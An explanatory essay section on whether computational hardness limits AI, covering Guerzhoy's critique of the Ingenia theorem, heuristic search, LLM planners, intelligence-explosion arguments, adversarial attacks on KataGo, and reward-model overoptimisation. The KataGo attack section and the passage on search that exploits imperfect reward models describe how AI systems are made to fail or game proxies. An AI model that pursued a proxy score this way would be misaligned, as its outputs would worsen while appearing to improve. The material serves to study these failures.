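They also write that any such system will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong in that many and still be right in nearly all of them. There are about 10^30 situations of 100 bits, so a system that is wrong in one of every million is wrong in about 10^24 of them and right in the other 99.9999 per cent.

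### Guerzhoy's objection

The main objection concerns the distribution *D*. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, including Hirahara's encrypted labels.

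The contradiction depends on this switch. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on encrypted labels, in which case it couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works if the method has to succeed on every distribution that is easy to sample, as the appendix to the original paper requires. But under that requirement, AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning arbitrary efficient rules from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known that some efficient rules are not learnable.

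Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves reflect the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the rules of grammar. The requirement that samples be easy to draw doesn't capture any of this structure, since a computer can just as easily generate gibberish.

Guerzhoy supports his diagnosis with a *reductio ad absurdum*. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and conclude that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that did it well. Guerzhoy also has a simpler example, which addresses the objection someone might raise that ImageNet is a limited task with pictures of limited size. Learning to separate bright pictures from dark ones by their average brightness is easy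 for pictures of any size, but the proof would apply to it equally well.

The low standard also makes the theorem harder to apply to people, although Van Rooij and colleagues present the standard as a concession that makes their result stronger. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are written replies. A program that always answers "I don't know" gives a reply that a person might give to many of the questions, whereas a random string of letters almost never does. So the program beats chance by a wide margin and solves AI-by-Learning for human replies, but no one would call it human-like. The hard cases in the theorem must therefore be distributions like Hirahara's, where no fixed answer helps.

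### Could the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. Guerzhoy sees several obstacles to this, including that a reduction requires a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has.

A defender of the theorem could argue that people can follow any instructions, so records of their behaviour include the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of which are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They can use pen and paper, but learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and the problem may become unnatural if the data leave them out. For example, neither a learner nor another person can predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key.

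A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learning system's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. This suits photographs because a cat looks like a cat wherever it appears in the frame. No inductive bias helps with every possible distribution, but the right one can make a particular kind of data much easier to learn. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody may ever find a good inductive bias for human behaviour in general, but he argues that no one has proved that finding one is impossible.

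He does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, or that the proof cannot be repaired. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved that general intelligence is inevitable.

### The dispute in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest restated the claim in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which a psychology journal published in June 2026. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" by machine learning, and warn psychologists not to replace human participants with AI systems. In the preprint, they wrote that such systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. In the published version, they wrote only that such systems "cannot realistically" do so in a way that is reliable across all domains. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release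 about the article, van Rooij was less cautious and said that even with astronomical resources technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

The article doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection, and its authors don't appear to have published a direct reply elsewhere. The objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues from the fact that the Earth is a physical system that produced people. If producing beings with human language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks people who accept the intractability claim should prefer to doubt that P ≠ NP.

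Evolution only had to produce one kind of intelligent being under the conditions on Earth, and that may have been feasible even if the general problem of producing such beings is NP-hard. Guerzhoy draws this distinction in his reply to the Ingenia theorem, comparing human behaviour to a single formula that may be easy to solve even though SAT is NP-complete.

### What the theorem supports

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The Ingenia theorem supports the conclusion that, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, no fast method can learn every distribution that has a short, efficient program, even to slightly better than chance. This result is a problem for anyone who promises a universal learner with a guaranteed running time, but it doesn't establish premise 3 of the hardness argument for a system that learns from people. Establishing that premise requires evidence that human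 behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

The more modest conclusion also has limits. Hirahara's theorem requires the learner to find a program only slightly longer than the shortest one that works. Engineers usually use far more weights than they need, and that kind of freedom removed the difficulty in Blum and Rivest's problem. But allowing a longer program wouldn't let a fast learner predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator.

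The theorem also gives no estimate of how much time or data the engineer would need. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take "astronomical" resources, but NP-hardness alone rules out only polynomial-time methods. They also conclude that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. To support that forecast, they would need a lower bound on the resources required to learn human behaviour in particular, at practical problem sizes, and no one has proved one.

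## How heuristic search performs and what more computation buys

Most programs that plan or play games estimate which options are promising and examine those first, instead of searching exhaustively. They stop when they have an answer or run out of time. Some of these programs are proven to give optimal or near-optimal answers, while others have only a record of good results. According to premise 4 of the hardness argument, none of them reliably gives good enough answers on the hard instances.

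### A* and the cost of certainty

Suppose the delivery robot must find the shortest drive from its depot to the clinic. One road crosses a bridge 4 km from the depot and 5 km from the clinic. The other goes through a market 3 km from the depot and 8 km from the clinic.

A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, keeps a list of places it has found but not yet explored. It gives each place *s* the total

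*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*),

where *g*(*s*) is the length of the shortest route to *s* found so far and *h*(*s*) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It always explores the place with the lowest total, and it stops when that place is the destination.

If *h* is the straight-line distance to the clinic, say 4 km from the bridge and 7 km from the market, the totals are 8 and 10 km. A* explores the bridge first and finds a route of 9 km. Since 9 is less than 10, it stops without exploring any road beyond the market.

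This is safe because a straight line is never longer than the road. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining distance is *admissible*. Until A* finishes, its list contains some place on the shortest route, with a total no greater than that route's length. A longer route to the clinic has a higher total, so A* can't accept it first. If the planner had wrongly estimated 8 km from the bridge, the bridge's total would have been 12 km, and the robot would have taken the 11 km route through the market.

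Weighted A* uses *g*(*s*) + *w* × *h*(*s*), with *w* greater than 1, so it more strongly favours places that look close to the goal. By the same reasoning, the place on the shortest route now has a total of at most *w* times that route's length, so the plan is at most *w* times as long as the shortest one. With *w* = 1.5, it is at most 50 per cent longer. This approximation guarantee doesn't limit the running time. Bylander's theorem covers the problem of finding any plan at all, so no choice of weight makes planning tractable in general unless P = PSPACE.

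A* can explore exponentially many states even when its estimates are never wrong by more than a small constant. "How Good is Almost Perfect?" (2008), by Malte Helmert and Gabriele Röger, proves this for several standard planning problems.

For example, suppose a robot has to move 40 parcels to the next room, one at a time. Every order is equally good, so each of the 2^40 possible sets of delivered parcels occurs in some optimal plan. If the estimate of the remaining actions is always one too low, then in each corresponding state, the actions taken so far plus the estimate add up to one less than the length of the best plan. A* must explore all of these states, about a trillion, before it can accept a plan.

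Nearly all this work goes into ruling out a plan that is one action shorter. Weighted A* with *w* = 1.1 would search almost directly towards the goal, and a planner that treated the parcels as interchangeable would need to record only how many it had moved. Finding a provably optimal plan may therefore take a trillion times as much computation as finding one that is at most 10 per cent too long, even when both searches return the same plan.

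### Monte Carlo tree search

A* needs an estimate for every state. *Monte Carlo tree search* gets its estimates by trying things out. To choose a move in a game, the program repeats four phases thousands of times:

1. *Selection.* It follows moves through the tree of positions it has built so far, using a fixed rule to choose each move.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
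3. *Simulation.* It plays on from there to the end of the game with quick, often random moves.
4. *Backpropagation.* It adds the result to the average score of every move on the path.

It then usually plays the move it has tried most often.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It picks the move with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln *p* / *n*),

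where *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move and *p* is the number of times it has visited the position. Suppose it has visited a position 100 times. It tried move A 80 times, with an average score of 0.6, and move B 20 times, with an average of 0.5. The bonus is about 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so it tries B next. If B keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to A.

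The sparse sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues gives every action the same number of samples, whereas UCT concentrates on the promising ones. UCT also converges in the limit, because the bonus for a neglected action keeps growing until UCT tries it again. Its *regret*, the total reward it loses by not always following the best path, grows only as the logarithm of the number of trials.

That statement is about very long runs, and *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows how long they may have to be. For example, an agent might face a corridor with 20 doors, where it can leave with a prize at each door or walk on. The prize is 0.95 at the first door and 0.90 at the second, falling steadily to 0 at the last, but walking past the last door earns 1. Until the agent has reached the end, every attempt to walk further makes walking on look worse. UCT's bonus does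 too little to offset this, because its formula comes from a theorem about samples from an unchanging source, while the rewards beyond a door depend on what the search chooses to do there.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended them to the selection rule that AlphaZero uses. Under that rule, the number of visits to one door must be at least the square of the number of visits to the next, divided by a constant, so the number of trials needed grows extremely fast as doors are added. With 20 doors, an exploration constant of 4 and no initial preference between leaving and walking on, their formula gives at least 2^256 trials, or about 10^77, before the program first earns the full prize. A complete tree with two choices at each of 20 steps has only about a million paths, so a computer could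 check them all. For ordinary UCT, the bound is a tower of nested exponentials, with more levels for longer corridors.

A program that remembered which exits it had already tried could avoid this trap, because the prizes never change. Orseau and Munos point out that their bounds don't cover such programs unless the tree continues forever beyond each exit.

Coquelin and Munos also designed rules with much better worst-case bounds. One of them uses far larger bonuses near the start of the tree. But if one half of a tree contained only zeros and the other half only ones, this rule would keep sampling both halves almost equally for a time exponential in the depth, while UCT would quickly start to favor the half with ones. Protection against the worst tree slows the search on easy ones, so designers who expect mostly easy trees have good reason to prefer UCT.

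### Paying for search in advance

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaces the random simulations with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program selects the move with the highest value of

average value + *c* × (the network's probability for the move) × √*p* / (1 + *n*),

so it looks first at the moves the network favours.

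It trains by playing against itself. In each position, a search of 800 simulations chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's choices and its value estimates match the game results. The next search starts from better guesses, so it gives the network better choices to learn from.

In this way, computation during training replaces work the program would otherwise do during the game. In DeepMind's 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although critics objected to the conditions under which Stockfish played. Training AlphaZero took a lot of computation, with about 5,000 specialised chips generating the training games.

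Search during play still contributes a lot. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go, was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone, choosing moves without search, was rated only 3,055. Under the usual rating formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much search could be replaced by training, using small AlphaZero-style programs that played the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until it was hardly searching at all.

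MuZero, from 2019, also learns the model it searches with, whereas AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero's model predicts only what the search uses: the reward, the likely final result and the promising moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and learned to play 57 Atari video games.

This is consistent with Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result that precomputation most likely can't give a fast agent an optimal policy in every POMDP. AlphaZero's network works because good positions in chess and Go share features it can learn. In the corridor, Orseau and Munos's bound wouldn't apply to a search guided by a network that had learned to favour walking on, but a network that had learned to favour leaving would make the search even slower. The reliability of a guided search therefore depends on the network, which may have blind spots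 that an opponent can exploit.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

MC-AIXI-CTW is a reduced version of AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues posted in 2009 and published in a journal in 2011. It uses a variant of UCT for tree search and replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a method called *context tree weighting*.

Context tree weighting predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A model in its class is a tree that specifies how many recent bits matter in each situation. For example, one tree might use only the last bit if it was 1, but the last three if it was 0. With contexts of up to *D* bits, there are more than 2^(2^(*D* − 1)) such trees. The method averages over them exactly, with simpler trees weighted more heavily. At each node of the largest tree it calculates

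½ × (the probability if this node looks no further back) + ½ × (the product of the results for the two longer contexts).

A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root, so updating the average takes about *D* steps. The enormous number of hypotheses therefore doesn't make inference harder. To get this speed, the agent gives up considering every computable environment. It has no compact way to represent a rule that depends on events long ago or on arithmetic.

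The agent learned small mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a Pac-Man game in which it could see only part of the board. Since then, researchers have mostly worked on the predictor. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to teach them to predict many kinds of pattern. Genewein and colleagues think this recipe could in principle approach universal prediction, but add that the theory of AIXI arguably hasn't been the main influence on modern AI.

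### Language models as planners

Early language models planned badly. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests. GPT-4 solved about a third of the block-stacking tasks, but almost none when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds taken from a 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of objects. Each language model had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a separate program checked every step of its plan. Any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, they gave LAMA, a strong conventional planner, up to 30 minutes per task.

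GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, the planner LAMA 204, DeepSeek R1 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 155. Several of the language models' valid plans had more than 500 steps. Replacing all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to LAMA, lowered GPT-5's score to 152 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 146. In a later version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the original tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner.

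The overall scores hide large differences between kinds of task. There were 45 of each kind:

| Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Stacking blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a maze) | 21 | 15 | 7 |

In the spanner tasks, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. Picking up every spanner on the way solves the problem. LAMA's estimates ignore that spanners get used up, so one spanner seems to be enough for all the nuts. Sokoban has no such simple strategy, since a careless push can trap a box permanently, and solving it is PSPACE-complete in general. This pattern suggests that GPT-5 did well mainly where it could recognise a strategy, and less well where the planner had to search.

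The models also use far more computing resources than LAMA, which ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that running DeepSeek R1 takes more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

A cheaper method is to have a language model write the estimate that guides a conventional search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models for 25 Python functions for each kind of task, tried them on training tasks and kept the best. The planner used *greedy best-first search*, which explores the state with the lowest *h* and ignores the path taken to reach it. It solved 373 of 720 test tasks with DeepSeek R1's functions, compared with 243 with FF, a standard hand-designed estimate. R1 wrote all its functions for about six dollars. The selected functions also worked on much larger tasks than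 the ones used to select them. In the blocks tasks, the largest had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing.

A bad function can make this planner slow, but it can't make it return an invalid plan, because the planner applies the actions itself. The plans may still be much longer than necessary. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) removed that drawback by having GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also prove in Lean that its estimates are admissible, so that A* returns optimal plans.

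For one kind of task, in which a lift carries passengers to their floors, the model's estimate adds up:

- two actions for each waiting passenger, who must get in and get out;
- one action for each passenger already in the lift;
- one action for each different floor the lift still has to visit.

With three passengers waiting, two in the lift and four floors to visit, the estimate is 12. The estimate is zero when everyone has arrived, and no single action lowers it by more than one, so it can't exceed the number of actions still needed. The proof covers every task of this kind, whatever its size, that passes some automatic checks.

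With five minutes of processor time per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, and Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. The spanner tasks account for much of the difference, and without them the scores were 209 and 191. Developing each estimate and its proof took the model a little over an hour on average and cost about 17 dollars.

Of the 595 test tasks with more objects than any training task of their kind, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13. LeanPlan, the best planner in the comparison, therefore failed on more than 90 per cent of these larger tasks within five minutes. It ran out of time or memory or, in three cases outside the competition set, rejected a task that didn't pass its checks. For an owner who can wait or use another method, such failures are much safer than a bad plan returned without warning. But Pereira and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies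 to the formal description of the task. If that description is wrong, an optimal plan may be unsafe in the real world.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) reports that general-purpose planning heuristics evolved by a language model beat the best hand-designed ones on tasks held back for testing, in both the number solved and the total time. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tested nine models on planning problems that require breaking large jobs into smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved 148 of 180 tasks, but four of the models, including GPT-5.2, produced a working heuristic for only one of the seven kinds of task. The researchers didn't change the prompt after seeing these failures, which may be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

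### What a thousand times more computation buys

If a program considers *b* options at each step and looks *D* steps ahead, it examines *b*^*D* sequences. Multiplying its computation by *k* therefore adds log *k* / log *b* steps. With 30 options, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, 1,000 times the computation lets it look about two steps further ahead.

Heuristic guidance reduces the number of options a search program needs to examine. Chess programs use *alpha–beta pruning*, which abandons a move once the program finds a reply that makes it worse than an alternative. If the program always examines the best moves first, the work grows as if each position had only about 5.5 moves (√30) instead of 30.

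| Options examined at each step | Extra steps from 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 |

The computation required still grows exponentially with search depth in every row, but a program that has learned to consider only two moves per position gains five times as much extra depth from the same increase in computation as one that considers every move.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation available for AI grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from better hardware and 2.5 from greater investment. They estimate that better algorithms add another factor of about 3, so *effective* computation grows roughly tenfold a year. Exhaustive search doesn't benefit from better algorithms, the largest of the three factors, because its algorithm never changes. If the other two factors continued for ten years, its computation would grow about 550,000 times,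 enough to search about four more steps ahead with 30 options at each step.

Extra depth is also a poor measure of how much more computation helps. In Jones's experiments with Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. In other areas the returns look smaller. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is roughly proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.05. On that trend, 1,000 times as much computation reduces the error by about 30 per cent. The formula doesn't measure how much more useful the model becomes, which depends on the task.

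### Naam's argument and the reply to it

In 2014 the computer scientist and author Ramez Naam argued that computational hardness makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design more and more capable successors, unlikely. He pointed out that many real problems, including exact route planning and some kinds of protein folding, become exponentially harder as they grow, and thought that designing minds might be similar. Even if the difficulty grew only as the square of the intelligence required, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of 2.

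The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, expands this into a general argument that hardness limits what AI can achieve:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
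5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. The consequences are still small when we add up all AI systems.

This argument doesn't require a design to depend on near-optimal search, so replies to premise 1 of the hardness argument don't answer it directly. Gwern considers this argument valid but thinks its premises are questionable or false.

His reply to the first two steps is that the theorems concern exact answers in the worst case. With 1,000 times the computation, an exact method such as Held–Karp can handle only about ten more cities. But by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that they could prove was within 0.05 per cent of the minimum length. Similarly, AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system from 2020, predicts the structures of many proteins accurately, although it doesn't solve the general protein-folding problem that Naam had in mind.

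Gwern objects to the third step, arguing that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same exponential growth while one has better code, specialised chips and a million times as many processors. This reply is weaker where the growth really is exponential, and Naam is right that the gains there are small. An agent with a million times the processors can look only about four steps further ahead in an exhaustive search with 30 options at each step, and can brute-force cipher keys only about 20 bits longer than its rival can.

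But the fourth step doesn't follow even then, because small gains can decide a competition. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3,358, compared with a peak of about 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. With those ratings, Komodo would be expected to score 94 per cent of the points against Carlsen. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern makes the same point about delivery companies. Their profits are a few per cent of revenue, so a company that saves 1 or 2 per cent through better routes gains a large advantage over its rivals. He answers the fifth step by arguing that small advantages add up when the winner of one round can invest the proceeds in the next.

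The last step leaves out how easily AI systems can be copied. A country needs millions of children and many years of training to produce one Go champion, whereas DeepMind can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Copying also undermines Naam's 70 per cent figure, since an AI that could design only a weaker successor would do better to copy itself. Gwern adds that Naam holds the available computation fixed in his models of slowing growth, although a capable AI could acquire more.

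Gwern makes a rough comparison with animal brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and he thinks each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before. Yet people reshaped the planet and went to the moon. Diminishing returns can therefore still have enormous consequences, though a further hundredfold increase might not have consequences on the same scale.

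Aaronson's remark that machines need only better imperfect heuristics than ours addresses a different part of the argument, whether machines should stop near the human level. If P ≠ NP limits computers, it presumably limits brains too, so it can't by itself explain why machines would stop there. Naam could accept this and still maintain that progress beyond that level will be slow, but he would need evidence about the actual returns to research and computation, because complexity classes don't measure them.

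Genewein and colleagues leave the speed of progress open because they don't know how far measured trends will continue, though they think those trends give some guidance over a limited range. If each equal improvement in capability requires ten times as much effective computation as the last, tenfold growth in computation every year produces steady progress rather than an explosion. If capability is proportional to effective computation, the same growth increases capability tenfold a year. Brute-force approximations to AIXI are at the slow end of this range. Current systems do better because training teaches them where to look, and theorems about worst-case search don't establish how much more of that knowledge there is to find.

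## Whether heuristic answers can be relied on

Ratings and competition scores average a method's performance over the games and tasks that happened to come up. Premise 4 of the hardness argument is about reliability, which requires a justified limit on a method's failures. A method can have an excellent average even when nobody can justify such a limit.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent's task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds in about 37 per cent of its tasks (0.99^100).

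A checker that catches 90 per cent of mistakes and lets the agent try again makes the agent much more reliable. Each attempt is right with probability 0.99, wrong and caught with probability 0.009, and wrong but missed with probability 0.001. The agent repeats a step only when the checker catches a mistake, so each step ends up right with probability 0.99/0.991, or about 99.9 per cent. The agent therefore gets all the steps in a 100-step task right about 90 per cent of the time.

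But a second attempt helps only if its result might differ from the first. Suppose the agent gets a particular 1 per cent of steps wrong on every attempt, and the checker has a 10 per cent chance of missing each wrong attempt. The agent then keeps trying until a wrong answer gets through, and its success rate is 37 per cent again. It would do better to stop at the first rejection and ask for help. It would still finish only 37 per cent of its tasks correctly, but it would stop another 57 per cent before any mistake got through. In the remaining 6 per cent or so, a mistake would get past the checker.

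Testing can also give an upper bound on an agent's failure rate. If an agent passes all of 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three instances in 1,000. This holds only if future instances are drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't cover instances chosen by an opponent looking for the agent's weaknesses.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

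The best-studied example is KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go that combines a neural network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on positions and use the output, but it had no access to the network's weights.

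The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules that KataGo used. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing couldn't change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

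They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough search for KataGo to play much better than any person.

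KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82 per cent of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72 per cent when it searched ten million, over 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

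In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more than twice as much training. It also tested a stronger defence, in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The table combines the paper's results with figures from two of the project's web pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

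| KataGo network | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on more ring positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
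| Same network | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Each defence worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on and failed against new ones. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find no harder to deal with than the original. In one that was not, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking back what it had lost. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

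*Adversarial policies in Go*, another of the project's pages, reports that ring attacks also work on five other strong Go programs. All of them use convolutional networks, so the researchers trained a program with a different kind of network, a transformer, and found it was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that none of the copies would create.

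These failures show that superhuman average performance is poor evidence of reliability when an opponent can choose the instances. They are weak evidence for premise 4, though, because amateurs can learn to recognise a threatened ring. A heuristic that handles these positions therefore exists, and KataGo didn't learn it. Computational hardness explains why KataGo can't calculate perfect play, but it doesn't explain why KataGo misses this threat.

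Since these tests, KataGo has gained transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis. Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks, but the earlier transformer's weakness is a reason not to assume that they are safe. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a handicap of two extra stones, although some analysts had thought that a person might need six (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had studied KataGo for months, but he won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's margin over the best human in ordinary play than of its blind spots.

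### When better search gives worse answers

KataGo's search became more reliable as it examined more positions. But a program that searches for the highest score can become less reliable as it examines more options if the score is only an estimate of what people want.

In 2019 Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne studied a neural network that translated from English to German. Such a network gives every possible translation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words and of stopping after the last one. Translation programs normally look for a probable sentence with *beam search*, a heuristic that keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne instead used an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one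 it had found, because adding a word can never raise a translation's probability.

For more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one. This can happen because each added word lowers a translation's probability. If a good translation has 20 words and the network gives each a probability of 80 per cent, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 1 per cent. If the network gives a 2 per cent chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Beam search produced useful translations partly because it failed to find the most probable ones.

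A related problem arises even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten routes all take 60 minutes, and the planner's estimate for each is equally likely to be five minutes too low or five minutes too high. At least one of the ten estimates is almost certain to be 55 minutes. The planner picks that route and predicts 55 minutes, but the trip takes 60. Choosing the option with the best estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too favourable, so the result is usually worse than predicted. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

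In this example every route is equally good, so the curse only makes the promise wrong. It leads to bad choices when some options have much larger errors than others. Suppose ordinary plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the planner scores them correctly. One plan in 1,000 is a disaster worth −100, but a mistake in the planner's model gives it a score of 20. The planner examines some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

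| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a disaster | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.9 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16.3 | −60 |

Going from one plan to ten raises the average true value by about 60 per cent, but with 100 plans the growing risk of disaster has pushed the average below its one-plan level. The score rises throughout, so someone looking only at the score would think the planner was improving.

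The same pattern appears when language models search for answers that a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's ratings, scores highly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it by using one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate its ratings. They generated *n* answers to a question, picked the one that a small model liked best and asked the large model to score it. The large model's score roughly followed the formula

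*d* × (*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. The quantity *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would normally write. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for instance, the true score is highest with about 150 answers to choose from, and is a third lower with 60,000.

In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers can give worse results as *n* grows if the reward model that scores them is imperfect. They also designed a selection method that avoids this by being more cautious about answers that the language model would rarely produce. So extra search doesn't have to be harmful if the method accounts for where its scores are likely to be wrong.

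These results affect the hardness argument, which assumes that a design needs near-optimal answers. When the objective is exact, such as the length of a route on a correct map, an answer that scores better is at least as good for the user. When the objective is an estimate, near-optimal search can make answers less reliable, so a designer may lose nothing by being unable to reach the exact optimum. This applies to LeCun's planner, whose predicted costs come from a learned model. Weak search is a haphazard safeguard, though, because a faster computer or a better heuristic removes it.

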